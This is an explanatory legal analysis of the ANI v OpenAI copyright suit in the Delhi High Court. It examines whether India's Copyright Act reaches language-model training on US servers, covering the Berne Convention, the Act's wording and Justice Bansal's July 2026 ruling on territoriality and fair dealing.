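# Indian copyright law and AI training on servers abroad: ANI v OpenAI

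## The dispute and the three questions of place

*ANI v OpenAI* is a copyright suit that the Indian news agency Asian News International (ANI) brought against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. ANI accuses OpenAI of copying its articles to train large language models, the programs that write ChatGPT's answers by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trains its models on servers in the United States, and one of its defences is that India's Copyright Act of 1957 does not govern what happens there. A judge provisionally rejected that defence on 24 July 2026, and OpenAI is trying to get the finding overturned. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the decision as the first in India on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright.

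### The parties and the suit

ANI sells news to other media. CMS (2026), a law firm that keeps a running summary of the case, says ANI has more than 100 bureaus in India and abroad, which supply edited feeds to television channels, audio to radio stations and wire copy to newspapers, magazines and websites. An ANI report can therefore appear at once on the agency's own site, aninews.in, and on its subscribers' sites. The international news agency Reuters owns 26% of ANI but says it has no part in ANI's business practices or operations (Reuters, *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI*, 2026).

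On 3 October 2024 ANI offered OpenAI a licence to its digital content for 7.5 million US dollars, according to the Delhi High Court's July 2026 judgment, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026). The same month OpenAI put aninews.in on a blocklist, which keeps the site out of future training but does not affect text OpenAI had already collected. ANI sued in November. According to the first order in the suit, the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr* (2024), ANI sought immediate orders to stop OpenAI from storing, publishing, reproducing or otherwise using its works, and to cut off ChatGPT's access to them wherever ANI or its subscribers had published them. ANI also wants OpenAI to delete what it has stored.

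ANI makes two claims. The training claim is that OpenAI infringed copyright by copying and storing ANI's articles to train its models. The output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those articles. Those answers appear on screens in Delhi, so the output claim has an obvious Indian connection. OpenAI nevertheless argued that ChatGPT's terms of use send disputes to the courts of San Francisco, and ANI replied that its copyright claim does not arise from those terms. The training claim concerns copies on machines abroad, and most of the argument about place concerns this claim.

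A single judge, Justice Amit Bansal, has heard the case so far. In an Indian High Court, one judge first decides a suit of this kind, and a Division Bench of two judges hears appeals. Justice Bansal appointed two amici curiae, independent lawyers who assist the court: Adarsh Ramanujan, a practising advocate, and Arul George Scaria, a law professor. OpenAI objected on the first day that the Delhi court had no territorial jurisdiction, and it repeated the objection on 28 January 2025. Justice Bansal decided that day to consider the objection together with ANI's application for an interim injunction (*ANI Media Pvt Ltd versus Open AI Inc & Anr*, Delhi High Court, 2025).

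An interim injunction is a temporary order that holds until the trial. To get one, ANI had to show a prima facie case, meaning a claim that looks sound on a first view of the papers. It also had to show that a refusal would hurt it more than the order would hurt OpenAI (the "balance of convenience") and that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. Any finding at this stage is also prima facie. It comes before witnesses give evidence and does not bind the court at trial. Justice Bansal closed his judgment by saying that his observations would have no bearing on the final outcome.

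The judge refused the injunction. He found that Indian law could apply to the training, but that a fair-dealing exception for private use and research protected it. ANI appealed, and on 15 September 2026 the High Court issued notice, which formally calls on the other side to respond (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal Against Denial Of Interim*). Although OpenAI had won, on 21 November it filed its own challenge to the finding that Indian law could apply.

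### Jurisdiction, applicable law and the place of copying

Three questions about place run through the case, and lawyers and reporters often answer one as if it were another.

Jurisdiction is the court's power to hear the case, and it depends on links between the court and the parties or events. The Copyright Act lets an owner sue where the owner does business, and ANI has its registered office in Delhi. OpenAI argued that it lacked such links itself. Reuters' *OpenAI tells India court ChatGPT data removal will breach US legal obligations* quotes OpenAI's filing of 10 January 2025, in which the company told the court it had "no office or permanent establishment in India". Dharmendra Chatur, a partner at a law firm that advises foreign technology companies, told Chaturvedi, Kalra and Vengattil of Reuters that this was "a pre-Internet era argument". He said Indian courts typically ask whether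 a website is accessible in India and offers services to customers there.

The applicable law is the national law that decides whether an act infringes copyright. Copyright lawyers widely accept a rule for choosing it, called *lex loci protectionis*. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* translates this as the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. A claim for protection in India falls under the Indian Act, and one for protection in the United States falls under the American statute. Under the principle of territoriality, each statute governs only acts done in its own country.

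The last question is where the copying happened. This is mostly a question of fact about machines and cables, although which of several events counts as the copying is a question of law. The photo agency Getty Images faced this issue in its British suit against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Mondaq's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* explains that Getty had difficulty proving that anyone had copied its pictures in the United Kingdom during training, for instance by downloading them onto hardware there. Getty withdrew the claim.

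An imaginary dispute over paper books shows that the three questions can have different answers. A publisher in Delhi owns the copyright in a novel. A printing company in Nairobi, which also has a sales office in Delhi, prints 5,000 copies without permission and sells all of them in Kenya. The publisher sues in Delhi. The court can hear the suit because the publisher does business in the city and the printer has an office there. The court then applies the Indian Act and finds no copying or selling in India, so the publisher loses under Indian law. It may still have a good claim under Kenyan law. If the printer later ships 200 copies to shops in Delhi, the import and the sales are new acts in India, and the publisher can sue again over them.

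A court may also apply another country's copyright law. In July 2026 the Munich Regional Court applied the US Copyright Act to Suno, an American company that had trained a music-generating model in the United States, and ruled that the training was not fair use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Throwing comity to the wind* (2026) called this part of the decision "stunning", and standard conflict-of-laws rules would have limited the German court to infringements in Germany. Justice Bansal, by contrast, decided ANI's application under the Indian Act alone. If that Act does not cover the training, ANI's training claim under it fails, even if the court clearly has the power to hear it.

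The last of the four issues that Justice Bansal framed in November 2024 invited confusion. It asked whether Indian courts had jurisdiction "considering that the servers of the defendants are located" in the United States, which mixed the question of where the copying took place with the question of who may hear the case. ANI argued that it could sue at its own place of business, so the location of OpenAI's servers did not matter. That is a fair answer on jurisdiction, but it does not address which country's law applies.

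By July 2026 Justice Bansal had dealt separately with whether the Delhi court could hear the suit and whether the Indian Copyright Act covered training abroad, but summaries of his ruling have tended to merge the two questions. TechnoLlama's *Llama in India* derives jurisdiction from ANI's main place of operations, "with the result that copying carried out in the USA fell within its reach", before turning to the argument about extraterritorial effect. The law firm AZB & Partners (2026) concluded that foreign AI companies cannot avoid "Indian jurisdiction" merely by putting their training servers abroad, but the passage it was summarising concerned the reach of the Act. Professor Scaria kept the questions separate, submitting that the Delhi court could hear the suit but that the Act did not cover training that takes place entirely abroad.

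### One article, from the newsroom to a screen in Delhi

Training a language model involves a series of copies on different machines, which may be in different places. The example below follows an imaginary ANI report that went online in March 2023. The technical steps largely follow the Delhi High Court's description, which Justice Bansal drew from the submissions of the parties and the amici and from common general knowledge. No trial has yet tested what OpenAI did with any particular ANI article.

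ANI's staff put the report on the web server for aninews.in, and subscribing newspapers put licensed copies on their own servers. These copies are lawful, but it isn't obvious where they are stored, because a publisher in Delhi can rent server space in Mumbai, Singapore or Virginia. Many large sites also use a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies of pages on machines around the world and answers each request from a nearby one.

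A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, then requests the page. The request contains the report's address but none of its text, so no new copy exists yet. The crawler runs wherever its operator has computers. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, OpenAI told the Delhi court that it "does not maintain any servers or data centres" in India. Developers can instead copy the report from Common Crawl, a large archive of pages already collected by someone else's crawler, without contacting ANI's site.

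The web server responds by sending the page in small packets. Routers in the countries along the route hold each packet for an instant but do not keep the report.

People who speak of access from India mean this stage. Justice Bansal's reasoning starts from "access of copyrighted works from India", and ANI told Reuters that training begins with taking content from its website in India. The phrase could mean that the crawler ran in India, that the web server was in India, or that the publisher has its business in India. The parties agree only about ANI's place of business. If a crawler in Virginia received an ANI report from a content delivery network's server in Virginia, the text did not leave India on that trip, even if ANI's journalists wrote it in Delhi. SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) raises a related objection, that OpenAI reached the works online and not "from India" as such. In his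 discussion of place, Justice Bansal made no finding on where the pages of aninews.in came from, which hosting contracts and server logs could show.

The next step produces OpenAI's first lasting copy, the full text of the report stored on a disk as part of the "raw data" for training. OpenAI says the disk is in the United States. Indian law treats electronic storage of a work as reproduction, so OpenAI would have no territorial argument about this step if the disk were in Bengaluru. Ramanujan thought OpenAI had probably copied ANI's publicly available works in this way. According to CMS, OpenAI also says that it neither owns nor leases the servers that hold the training data, which opens a further argument about who made the copy.

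Software then filters the raw data. It scores each document for quality, often by comparing it with books and reputable websites, and removes toxic material. If an ANI report passes these filters, tokenisation splits it into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives each one a number. ANI regards the result as its own text in numerical form. Servers in the United States can then hold both the original text and the numerical version.

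During training itself, the computers repeatedly give the model passages with some words hidden, compare its predictions with the original words and adjust its internal numbers. While doing this, they hold pieces of the tokenised report in working memory. The finished model is a very large set of numbers, and the parties dispute whether any copy of the report survives in it. OpenAI maintains that the model stores no training data and cannot consult that data after training, while ANI maintains that the model memorises articles. TechnoLlama notes that the parties, the intervenors and the amici all accepted that training took place in the United States.

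After tuning the model further on sample instructions and answers, OpenAI loads it onto the servers that deal with users. Each of those servers then also holds a copy of the report, but only if the model contains it. OpenAI told the court in its early filings that these servers were also outside India.

Finally, a user in Delhi types a question, which goes to a server abroad, where the model generates an answer that is sent back. If the answer repeats a substantial part of ANI's wording, a new copy appears on a screen in India. An answer that gives only the facts copies nothing that copyright protects. Justice Bansal treated the answers ANI obtained with its own prompts as occurring within the Delhi court's territory.

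### Text that ChatGPT fetches when someone asks

ChatGPT can also use an article that OpenAI never used to train the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches outside sources after the user asks a question and gives the text it finds to the model, which answers using both that text and what it learned in training. The server holds a copy of the retrieved text while the model works, but the model's internal numbers do not change.

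ANI's own examples seem to belong here. One was an interview with the mother of the Indian javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, which ANI published on 9 August 2024. According to the Delhi High Court, the models available to ANI before it sued were GPT-4, whose training ended in April 2022, and GPT-4o, whose training ended in April 2024. Every article in Justice Bansal's table dated from August or September 2024, so he inferred that ChatGPT had fetched them live. The imaginary report of March 2023 could have been in the training data of GPT-4o but not of GPT-4.

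The difference affects the argument about place. A developer copies an article for training months before anyone asks about it, and no user in India is involved. A RAG system makes a copy because a user, who may be in Delhi, has just typed a question, so the copy has a closer link with India even when the server is in the United States. However, ANI did not plead RAG in its complaint, and counsel raised it only in argument. Ramanujan submitted that whether RAG infringes ANI's copyright should wait for a trial.

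## What the Berne Convention and India's Copyright Act say about place

According to Bar & Bench's *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, OpenAI argued in the Delhi High Court that its training happened entirely outside India, so applying the Copyright Act to it would stretch the Act too far. The argument relies on the principle of territoriality. Lawyers infer this principle from several provisions of the Indian Act and the main copyright treaty, the Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works, since neither states it in a single sentence. Those provisions leave room for argument about a copy that crosses a border.

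### A separate copyright in each country

The Berne Convention dates from 1886, and its members last revised it substantially in 1971. India has belonged to it since 1928 and the United States since 1989. Each member promises to protect works from the others, but the convention does not create a worldwide copyright.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the Berne Convention, publishes its authentic English text. Under Article 5(1), every member country other than a work's country of origin must give the work's author the same rights it gives its own nationals, a rule lawyers call national treatment. It must also give the author certain minimum rights laid down in the Convention.

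WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention*, published in 1978, illustrates the rule with a Senegalese author who first publishes a work in the Ivory Coast. If someone infringes the copyright in France, France must treat the work as if a French author had written it and published it in France. The author relies on French rights there, whatever rights Senegal or the Ivory Coast would give. By the same rule, an ANI article copied in Virginia has the protection that American law gives to an American agency's article. That may be more or less protection than it has in India because, as the Guide notes, the scope of protection varies from country to country.

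Article 5(2) also bars member countries from making protection depend on a formality, such as registering the work or depositing a copy. It makes protection in each country independent of protection in the country of origin, so the owner of a single news article holds many national copyrights, each with its own limits and exceptions. The country where OpenAI copied an ANI article therefore determines whether India's fair dealing exceptions or the differently worded American defence of fair use applies.

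Other articles of the Convention also treat national copyright laws as separate. Article 11*bis*(2) lets a country set conditions on broadcasting rights, such as allowing broadcasters to use works for a fee without asking the author, but those conditions apply only in that country. Article 13(3) covers music recordings made lawfully under one country's special rules. If someone imports them without permission into a country that treats them as infringing, that country may seize them. The recordings remain lawful where they were made, and the second country's law takes effect on import.

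Under Article 5(3), domestic law governs protection in a work's country of origin, normally the country of first publication. The Guide explains, for example, that the Convention does not deal with a work that an Indian author publishes in India, because the case has no foreign element. ANI is an Indian company suing in India over articles from an Indian newsroom, so the works are not foreign, though the copying may have taken place abroad.

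Online publication complicates that point slightly. When an owner publishes a work in several member countries within 30 days, the country of origin under Article 5(4) is the one with the shortest term of protection. An article that appears everywhere at once might therefore have a country of origin other than India. Lawyers also disagree about whether putting a text online counts as publication under the Convention, since Article 3(3) excludes communication by wire. ANI keeps its copyright in India either way, because the Indian Act also protects works from other Berne countries. The Convention is therefore mainly background to the case, and whether Indian law covers the training depends on the Indian Act.

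### The country "where protection is claimed"

The Berne Convention's best-known provision on place, at the end of Article 5(2), leaves the extent of protection and the author's means of redress to "the laws of the country where protection is claimed". Lawyers have read that phrase in two ways.

On the forum reading, owners claim protection in the country where they bring the suit, so a court always applies its own copyright law. The reference to "means of redress" gives this reading some support, since courts normally follow their own rules on remedies and procedure. It is also convenient, because a judge in Delhi would never need evidence of American law. But an owner could change the applicable law by choosing a different court. Suppose a novelist discovers a copy of a novel on a disk in Virginia and can bring a suit in Delhi, Munich or San Francisco against the person who made it. On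 the forum reading, the same copy in Virginia could be lawful in one suit and infringing in another.

On the protecting-country reading, the phrase means the country for whose territory the owner claims protection. American law would govern a novelist's claim over copying in Virginia, and Indian law would govern a claim over sales in Delhi, whichever court hears the suit. The European Union adopted this rule, known as *lex loci protectionis*, in 2007 in Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, which sets out which country's law applies to civil wrongs. The Regulation refers to the country "for which" the owner claims protection, which removes the ambiguity of Berne's "where". This reading is harder on owners whose works circulate widely, because they may have to prove infringement country by country.

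The WIPO Guide fits the protecting-country reading better. It says authors usually sue in the country where their rights were infringed, but may prefer to sue elsewhere, for example where the defendant has assets that could pay the damages. The court must then use private international law, the rules for choosing between the laws of different countries. That advice would make little sense if Article 5(2) already required every court to apply its own copyright law. However, the Guide does not bind any court, and it discusses the point in only a few sentences.

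The choice between the two readings matters less to the training claim than the debate might suggest. ANI sues in India and relies on Indian copyright, so both readings lead to the Indian Act. Neither reading widens the Act, so if it covers only copying in India, a judge applying Indian law must apply that limit.

### Digital storage and the gap in the treaties

Article 9(1) of the Convention gives authors the exclusive right to authorise reproduction of their works "in any manner or form". Berne members added this general reproduction right in 1967, when most copies were on paper, film or tape. Under Article 9(2), a country may allow copying without permission in certain special cases, provided the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

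In December 1996 a diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty, which supplements Berne for digital networks, along with agreed statements on how to interpret it. India joined the treaty in 2018. Under the agreed statement on Article 1(4), the reproduction right in Article 9 of Berne fully applies in the digital environment, and storing a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium is a reproduction (WIPO, 1996).

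The statement helps ANI on what counts as a copy. A developer that saves the full text of an article on a training server has reproduced it, even if nobody ever prints or reads it there. The statement is more useful to OpenAI on the question of place. If storage is the reproduction, the obvious place of reproduction is where the disk is, and OpenAI says its disks are in the United States. ANI can answer that the statement defines a kind of copy, not where the copying happens. The statement does not rule out the view that copying began when someone requested the text from India, but ANI would need other support for that view because the statement concerns only storage.

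The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, makes most of Berne part of international trade law. Article 9(1) in WIPO's text of TRIPS requires members to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of Berne and its Appendix, except for the rights in Article 6*bis*, which let authors insist on credit and object to distortions of their work. Article 3 of TRIPS repeats the principle of national treatment. A country that breaks these rules can therefore face a trade dispute as well as a complaint under Berne.

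Article 1(1) of TRIPS allows members to give more extensive protection than the agreement requires, as long as that protection does not contravene the agreement. Berne also permits countries to go further. ANI could use this to argue that the treaties do not prevent India from protecting its news agencies generously. OpenAI could reply that giving more protection within India does not extend Indian control to copying in the United States, where American law governs the extent of protection. TRIPS has no provision that deals directly with that disagreement.

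None of the three treaties defines where a copy is made when text passes over a network from one country to another, or settles whether two countries can each treat the same transfer as an act on their own territory. Berne's rules for copies that cross borders suit physical objects, such as crates of books, whose location is clear. Under Article 16, for example, any member country that protects a work may seize infringing copies of it, including copies from a country where the work has no protection. With a download, a person in one country may give the instruction, a server in another may send the text, and a disk in a third may store it. The treaties leave national legislatures and courts to decide which of those events matters.

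### The words of the Indian Act

Under section 1(2) of the Copyright Act 1957, the Act "extends to the whole of India" (WIPO's text). Indian statutes commonly use this wording to identify the territory where they are law. OpenAI can read it as confining the Act to events in India. It could also simply make clear that the Act applies in every Indian state, in which case it settles little about copying abroad.

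Section 13(1) is more informative because it concerns the right itself. It says that copyright "shall subsist throughout India" in original literary works, among others. If an owner's right under the Act exists in India, copying in Virginia does not obviously interfere with it, and whatever right the owner has there comes from American law. ANI would answer that a right can exist throughout India and still forbid some acts elsewhere, much as a contract can give a person in Delhi the right to stop somebody from doing something in London.

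For literary works such as news articles, section 14(a)(i) gives the copyright owner the exclusive right "to reproduce the work in any material form", including by storing it electronically. The section has no words limiting the act to India. Under section 51(a)(i), "any person" who does something the Act reserves to the owner without a licence infringes copyright. This section also does not specify where the act must occur.

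British law is more explicit about place. Section 16 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives the owner the exclusive right to copy the work, among other acts, "in the United Kingdom". Getty Images therefore needed evidence that somebody had copied its pictures there. India's Act has no such phrase, so ANI can argue that India's Parliament could have written a territorial limit, as the British Parliament did, but did not.

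The history of the Indian Act weakens that argument. Before 1957, India used a modified version of Britain's Copyright Act of 1911, which section 79 of the Indian Act repealed. The 1911 Act provided that copyright existed throughout the parts of the British dominions to which the Act extended, and then defined the owner's rights without repeating the territory. Sections 13 and 14 of the Indian Act follow the same pattern. Section 14 may therefore lack territorial words because its drafters kept the older structure, in which the limit comes from the earlier provision, here section 13. The American statute also lists the owner's exclusive rights without territorial words, yet American courts presume that it covers only acts in the United States.

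Section 40 creates a bigger problem for a worldwide reading of section 14. It allows the Indian government to extend the Act to foreign works, which it did in the International Copyright Order of 1999. Paragraph 3 in WIPO's text of the Order applies most of the Act to works first made or published in the listed countries, as if they were first published in India. The list includes the United States and more than 100 other Berne members. Paragraph 7 adds that the copyright term of such a work cannot be longer in India than in its country of origin. The Order thus carries out India's duty of national treatment. It concerns which works have copyright in India and does not mention where copying must take place to infringe.

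If section 14 covered copying anywhere in the world, a printer in Toronto who made 500 unauthorised copies of an American novel and sold them all in Canada would infringe Indian copyright, because the Order treats the novel as if it had first appeared in India. A printer who infringed knowingly would also commit a crime under section 63, normally punishable by six months to three years in prison. India's Parliament is unlikely to have meant the Act to cover such copying.

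ANI can avoid that result by arguing that the Act covers copying abroad only when the copying has a real link with India, such as the use of an Indian publisher's website. This would exclude the Toronto printer and include OpenAI, but sections 14 and 51 contain no such test. Their literal words cover copying everywhere, though the most natural reading alongside section 13 limits them to copying in India. Judges or a new statute would have to supply a rule that covers only some foreign copying.

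Section 51(b)(iv) makes it an infringement to import infringing copies into India, so the Act can apply to foreign copies when they arrive. Section 34(2) allows an Indian copyright society, a body that licenses works for many owners, to make agreements with foreign societies that administer "rights corresponding to rights under this Act". The word "corresponding" suggests that the foreign rights are separate from those under the Act.

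Section 19 gives ANI a little support. It requires a written transfer of copyright to specify its territorial extent, and section 19(6) limits the transfer to India if it does not. This implies that a transfer can cover other countries, so perhaps the copyright itself extends beyond India. But publishers often transfer their Indian, British and American rights in one contract, and section 19 can be read as a rule for interpreting such contracts. Parliament probably would not have used a provision on transfers to extend Indian copyright worldwide.

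Section 62 lets copyright owners sue where they do business. It concerns only jurisdiction and does not add to the infringing acts listed in section 51.

Together, these sections favour the territorial reading of the Act, which Professor Scaria also put to the court. But that reading is inferred from the scheme of the statute, and a court could apply the Act to copying with a strong Indian connection without contradicting any express words.

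### What Parliament may do abroad, and what it has done

Even if the Act does not clearly cover copying abroad, India's Constitution does not prevent Parliament from passing a law that would. Parliament may make laws for the whole or any part of India under Article 245(1), and under Article 245(2) its laws are not invalid merely because they would operate outside the country.

The Supreme Court explained the limits of that power in *GVK Industries v Income Tax Officer* (2011). The case began as a dispute over Indian tax on the fee of a Swiss firm that GVK, an Indian power company, had hired to advise it on raising money for a project. On the larger constitutional question, a bench of five judges held that Parliament may legislate about events abroad if those events have, or Parliament expects them to have, some effect on India or on the interests of people in India. This connection, which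 lawyers call a nexus, must be real but can be indirect. The judges also held that Parliament may not make laws for a foreign territory with no connection to India.

A statute that regulated OpenAI's use of Indian news would probably pass this test. The articles come from an Indian business, ChatGPT has users in India, and Parliament could reasonably expect unlicensed training to affect the income of Indian publishers. A statute that regulated the Toronto printer would fail, because that printing has no effect in India.

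But *GVK Industries* was about whether Parliament has the power to pass an extraterritorial law. ANI also has to show that Parliament used that power when it passed the Copyright Act. A nexus with India isn't enough to show this, because it can make an extraterritorial statute valid but doesn't extend a domestic one abroad. Courts in India and other common-law countries generally presume that a statute applies only to conduct within the country unless its wording indicates otherwise.

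Parliament has used clear words when it wanted a law to apply abroad. The Information Technology Act 2000 also extends to the whole of India, but its opening section applies it to offences and contraventions committed outside the country as well. Section 75 limits this to conduct involving a computer, computer system or network in India. The Competition Act 2002 allows the competition regulator to inquire into agreements made abroad that harm competition in India. Each statute has a rule for foreign conduct and specifies the link to India that it requires. The Copyright Act has no such provisions, and Parliament added none when it amended the Act for digital technology in 2012.

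ANI's best reply is that the presumption is only an aid to interpretation. The words of section 14 are general, and because Article 245(2) protects laws that operate abroad, a judge has no constitutional reason to read them narrowly. Parliament also wrote most of the Act before a company could copy a whole website from another continent, so the lack of a rule for that case proves little about what it wanted. According to Mondaq's summary, Justice Bansal reasoned that courts must apply territoriality flexibly in an era of cloud computing, because infringers could otherwise evade Indian law by putting their servers overseas. These are good reasons for having a rule about foreign servers, but it is less clear that they show the 1957 Act already contains one, particularly when Parliament could write the rule itself and choose which links to India would bring a case within it.

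### An American copyright claim in a Delhi court

If India's Copyright Act applies only to copying in India, the American statute still covers copying in Virginia. ANI might then be able to ask the Delhi court to apply American law, a possibility Justice Bansal did not need to consider.

The Berne Convention does not seem to prevent a court from hearing a claim about copyright infringement abroad. According to the WIPO Guide, authors will sometimes sue outside the country of infringement, and the Munich court applied American copyright law to Suno in July 2026. The leading British authority is *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), in which the film company accused an English prop maker of infringing its American copyright by selling replica *Star Wars* Stormtrooper helmets to customers in the United States. The UK Supreme Court held that an English court could hear that claim because it had power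 over the defendant. English judgments do not bind Indian courts, though Indian judges often find them persuasive.

ANI would face more obstacles in Delhi than the film company did in London. One is that the special rule in section 62, which lets owners sue where they do business, covers infringement of rights under the Indian Act. For a claim under American copyright law, ANI would probably have to rely on the general Code of Civil Procedure, under which jurisdiction depends mainly on where the defendant does business and where the events behind the claim occurred.

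OpenAI could also cite section 16 of the Indian Act, which says that no one is entitled to copyright except under that Act or another law in force. Read strictly, this would prevent an Indian court from recognising American copyright at all. Section 16 is probably better read as preventing people from inventing extra copyrights within Indian law. On that reading, a court that applies American law to American events is not creating a new Indian right.

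The rule for deciding which country's law governs a civil wrong committed abroad could cause more trouble for ANI. Under the old English rule from *Phillips v Eyre* (1870), a claimant had to show that the act would have been a wrong if the defendant had done it in England, and that the law of the place where it happened did not justify it. Britain replaced this test for most wrongs by statute in 1995. India has no comparable statute, so OpenAI could ask the Delhi court to apply the common-law test.

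ANI would then have to show that the training would have infringed copyright if OpenAI had carried it out in India. Justice Bansal has provisionally found that the fair-dealing exception would have covered it. Unless ANI overturned that finding, its American claim could fail before the court reached American law. If the court did reach it, ANI would need expert evidence on the American statute, and OpenAI would plead fair use. ANI could avoid the Indian obstacles by suing in the United States, where a court would apply American law to the copying.

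## The July 2026 ruling in ANI v OpenAI

The wording of India's Copyright Act favours a territorial limit but leaves a judge some room to act on a strong link with India. Justice Amit Bansal did so in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), a 135-page judgment delivered on 24 July after 21 hearings. He addressed the question of place first because he thought he had to settle the court's jurisdiction before anything else. Most of that discussion, in paragraphs 36 to 55, records other people's arguments. His own reasoning on whether the Act covers training abroad fills six paragraphs, two of which are mostly quotations from earlier cases.

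### The arguments about place

OpenAI's senior counsel, Amit Sibal, first argued that ANI had combined two claims, one about training and one about ChatGPT's answers, and had to connect each with India. He said that answers appearing in Delhi could not connect the training claim with India, because the training took place abroad on data stored abroad. He added that Parliament never meant the Copyright Act to apply outside the country.

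Sibal also had to deal with *Banyan Tree v Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009), in which a Division Bench of the same court considered when an Indian court may hear a suit against the operator of a distant website. The test is whether the operator deliberately sought business from people in the court's area, known as purposeful availment. OpenAI has paying users in Delhi, but Sibal answered that the test could not be used to give the court jurisdiction over events that happened outside India.

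ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, argued mainly about jurisdiction. He said the location of the servers did not matter because ANI had its registered office in Delhi and OpenAI advertised and collected subscription fees there. Groups representing news publishers, book publishers and record companies intervened on ANI's side and made similar points. In Justice Bansal's summary of their submissions on location, neither ANI nor its supporters explained why the Indian Act would cover a copy made on an American server.

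Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the court's two advisers, submitted that training involves accessing data from India and transmitting it out of the country before storing it overseas. He argued that the court should therefore consider the whole process, rather than let the foreign location of the last stage decide the matter.

The other adviser, Professor Arul George Scaria, agreed that the Delhi court could hear the suit. Thapliyal (2025) reported in *Delhi High Court Has Jurisdiction To Hear ANI's Copyright Infringement Suit* that Scaria told the court this in February 2025. Scaria's written submission, which Chaturvedi and colleagues saw, called it "evident" that OpenAI was offering interactive services to users in India. But he sided with OpenAI on the reach of the Act. He submitted that the entire training process occurred outside India and that OpenAI's access to data from India did not bring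 that process under Indian copyright law. He also cited Getty Images' withdrawal of its training claim in Britain.

The two advisers disagreed about whether fetching a page is part of copying it, not about what OpenAI had done. If someone borrows a book from a library in Delhi, flies to Dubai and photocopies it there, the borrowing makes the copying possible, but the copying happens in Dubai. Scaria's view treats a download the same way. Ramanujan could answer that a download has no equivalent of the flight, because requesting, sending and saving the page form one automatic operation that may take less than a second, with no interval in which the text has been fetched but not copied.

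### Justice Bansal's reasoning

Justice Bansal readily found that the court could hear the case. OpenAI accepted that ANI had its principal place of business in Delhi, which was enough under section 62(2) of the Copyright Act. He also relied on section 20 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the general rule on where to sue, because OpenAI offered its services to people in Delhi and ChatGPT had answered ANI's prompts there. He did not discuss the clause in ChatGPT's terms of use that sends disputes to San Francisco.

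SpicyIP objected to his use of section 20 because, if a chatbot's answer to the claimant's own prompt helps to establish jurisdiction, claimants can choose a court by where they enter the prompt. That could matter in other suits, especially where the claimant cannot use section 62. It made no difference in ANI's case because ANI's registered office was a sufficient basis for suing in Delhi.

On the applicable law, Justice Bansal accepted without reservation that the Copyright Act does not operate outside India. But under his chain-of-events reasoning, the training was only partly foreign. He called storage on American servers "a terminal step in the chain of events", a chain that began with access to the works from India and their transmission abroad. Nothing in the Act, he wrote, required him to "sever the chain of events and examine only the last step".

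In support, he argued that if only the last step counted, infringers could escape Indian copyright law by moving that step to a server in another country. He drew on *Neetu Singh v Telegram* (2022), in which another judge of the court had refused to let a messaging service's use of servers in Singapore leave copyright owners without a remedy.

In paragraph 54, Justice Bansal added a separate argument. He thought that OpenAI's scraping and training could not be "entirely divorced" from the output claim, and he was not inclined to treat the two claims separately, because ChatGPT's answers relied on the training and appeared in Delhi. A court could accept this argument without the chain-of-events reasoning, or the reverse, since this one depends on where people read the answers and the other depends on where the articles came from before they reached the American server.

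The judge's conclusion in paragraph 55 is more cautious than his reasoning. On a prima facie view, he wrote, "it cannot be said at this stage" that the training claim would involve extraterritorial application of the Act. A few paragraphs earlier he had stated the point about jurisdiction positively, with the words "I hold", but he never held in the same way that the Act governs training in the United States. Read literally, paragraph 55 decides only that OpenAI had not yet shown that the Act was inapplicable.

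Some summaries make the ruling sound firmer than it was. Srinivas and Vinu wrote that the Act applied, partly because ANI had its principal place of business in India, but Justice Bansal used that fact only to decide jurisdiction. They took the ruling to cover mostly foreign conduct whenever one step of it occurs in India. AZB & Partners kept closer to his words, reporting that the servers' location was "not decisive". The difference matters because OpenAI may still prove at trial where its crawlers ran and which servers sent them ANI's pages, and that evidence could show that no step occurred in India.

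### Storage, fair dealing and the answers

Justice Bansal then had to decide whether the training infringed the Act, and he started with storage. In 1994 Parliament had added electronic storage to the owner's right of reproduction in section 14. He read the section as covering both temporary and permanent storage, whatever its purpose. Scaria had argued that the Act gives owners no separate right over storage, so storing a work without further reproduction infringes nothing. Justice Bansal preferred Ramanujan's view that storing the text once is enough, even if the developer deletes it after training. OpenAI admitted that it stored ANI's works at least temporarily, so it needed an exception.

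It relied on section 52(1)(a)(i), which permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". Justice Bansal rejected three objections from ANI. ANI argued that the exception excludes commercial use, but he noted that several other exceptions in section 52 do so expressly and this one does not. ANI also argued that the exception does not cover use that starts from an infringing copy, as it said OpenAI's had. He read that restriction as applying only to computer programs, and added that OpenAI had in any case taken articles that were free to read on ANI's site. ANI and Ramanujan argued that only an individual can make private use of a work. Justice Bansal thought that a company could too, if it kept the material to itself, and that machine learning could count as research.

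He then asked whether the dealing was fair. He found no sign that OpenAI had used the stored articles for anything except training, and no evidence that ANI had lost subscribers or revenue. He also gave weight to the public benefits of ChatGPT, including translation, education and tools for disabled people.

Commentators differ on this part of the ruling. TechnoLlama, the blog of the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz, called the use of the private-use exception "astute", since India has no exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text. Srinivas and Vinu doubted it for the same reason. In their view, the judge had stretched "research" to create an exception that Parliament has not yet added to the law.

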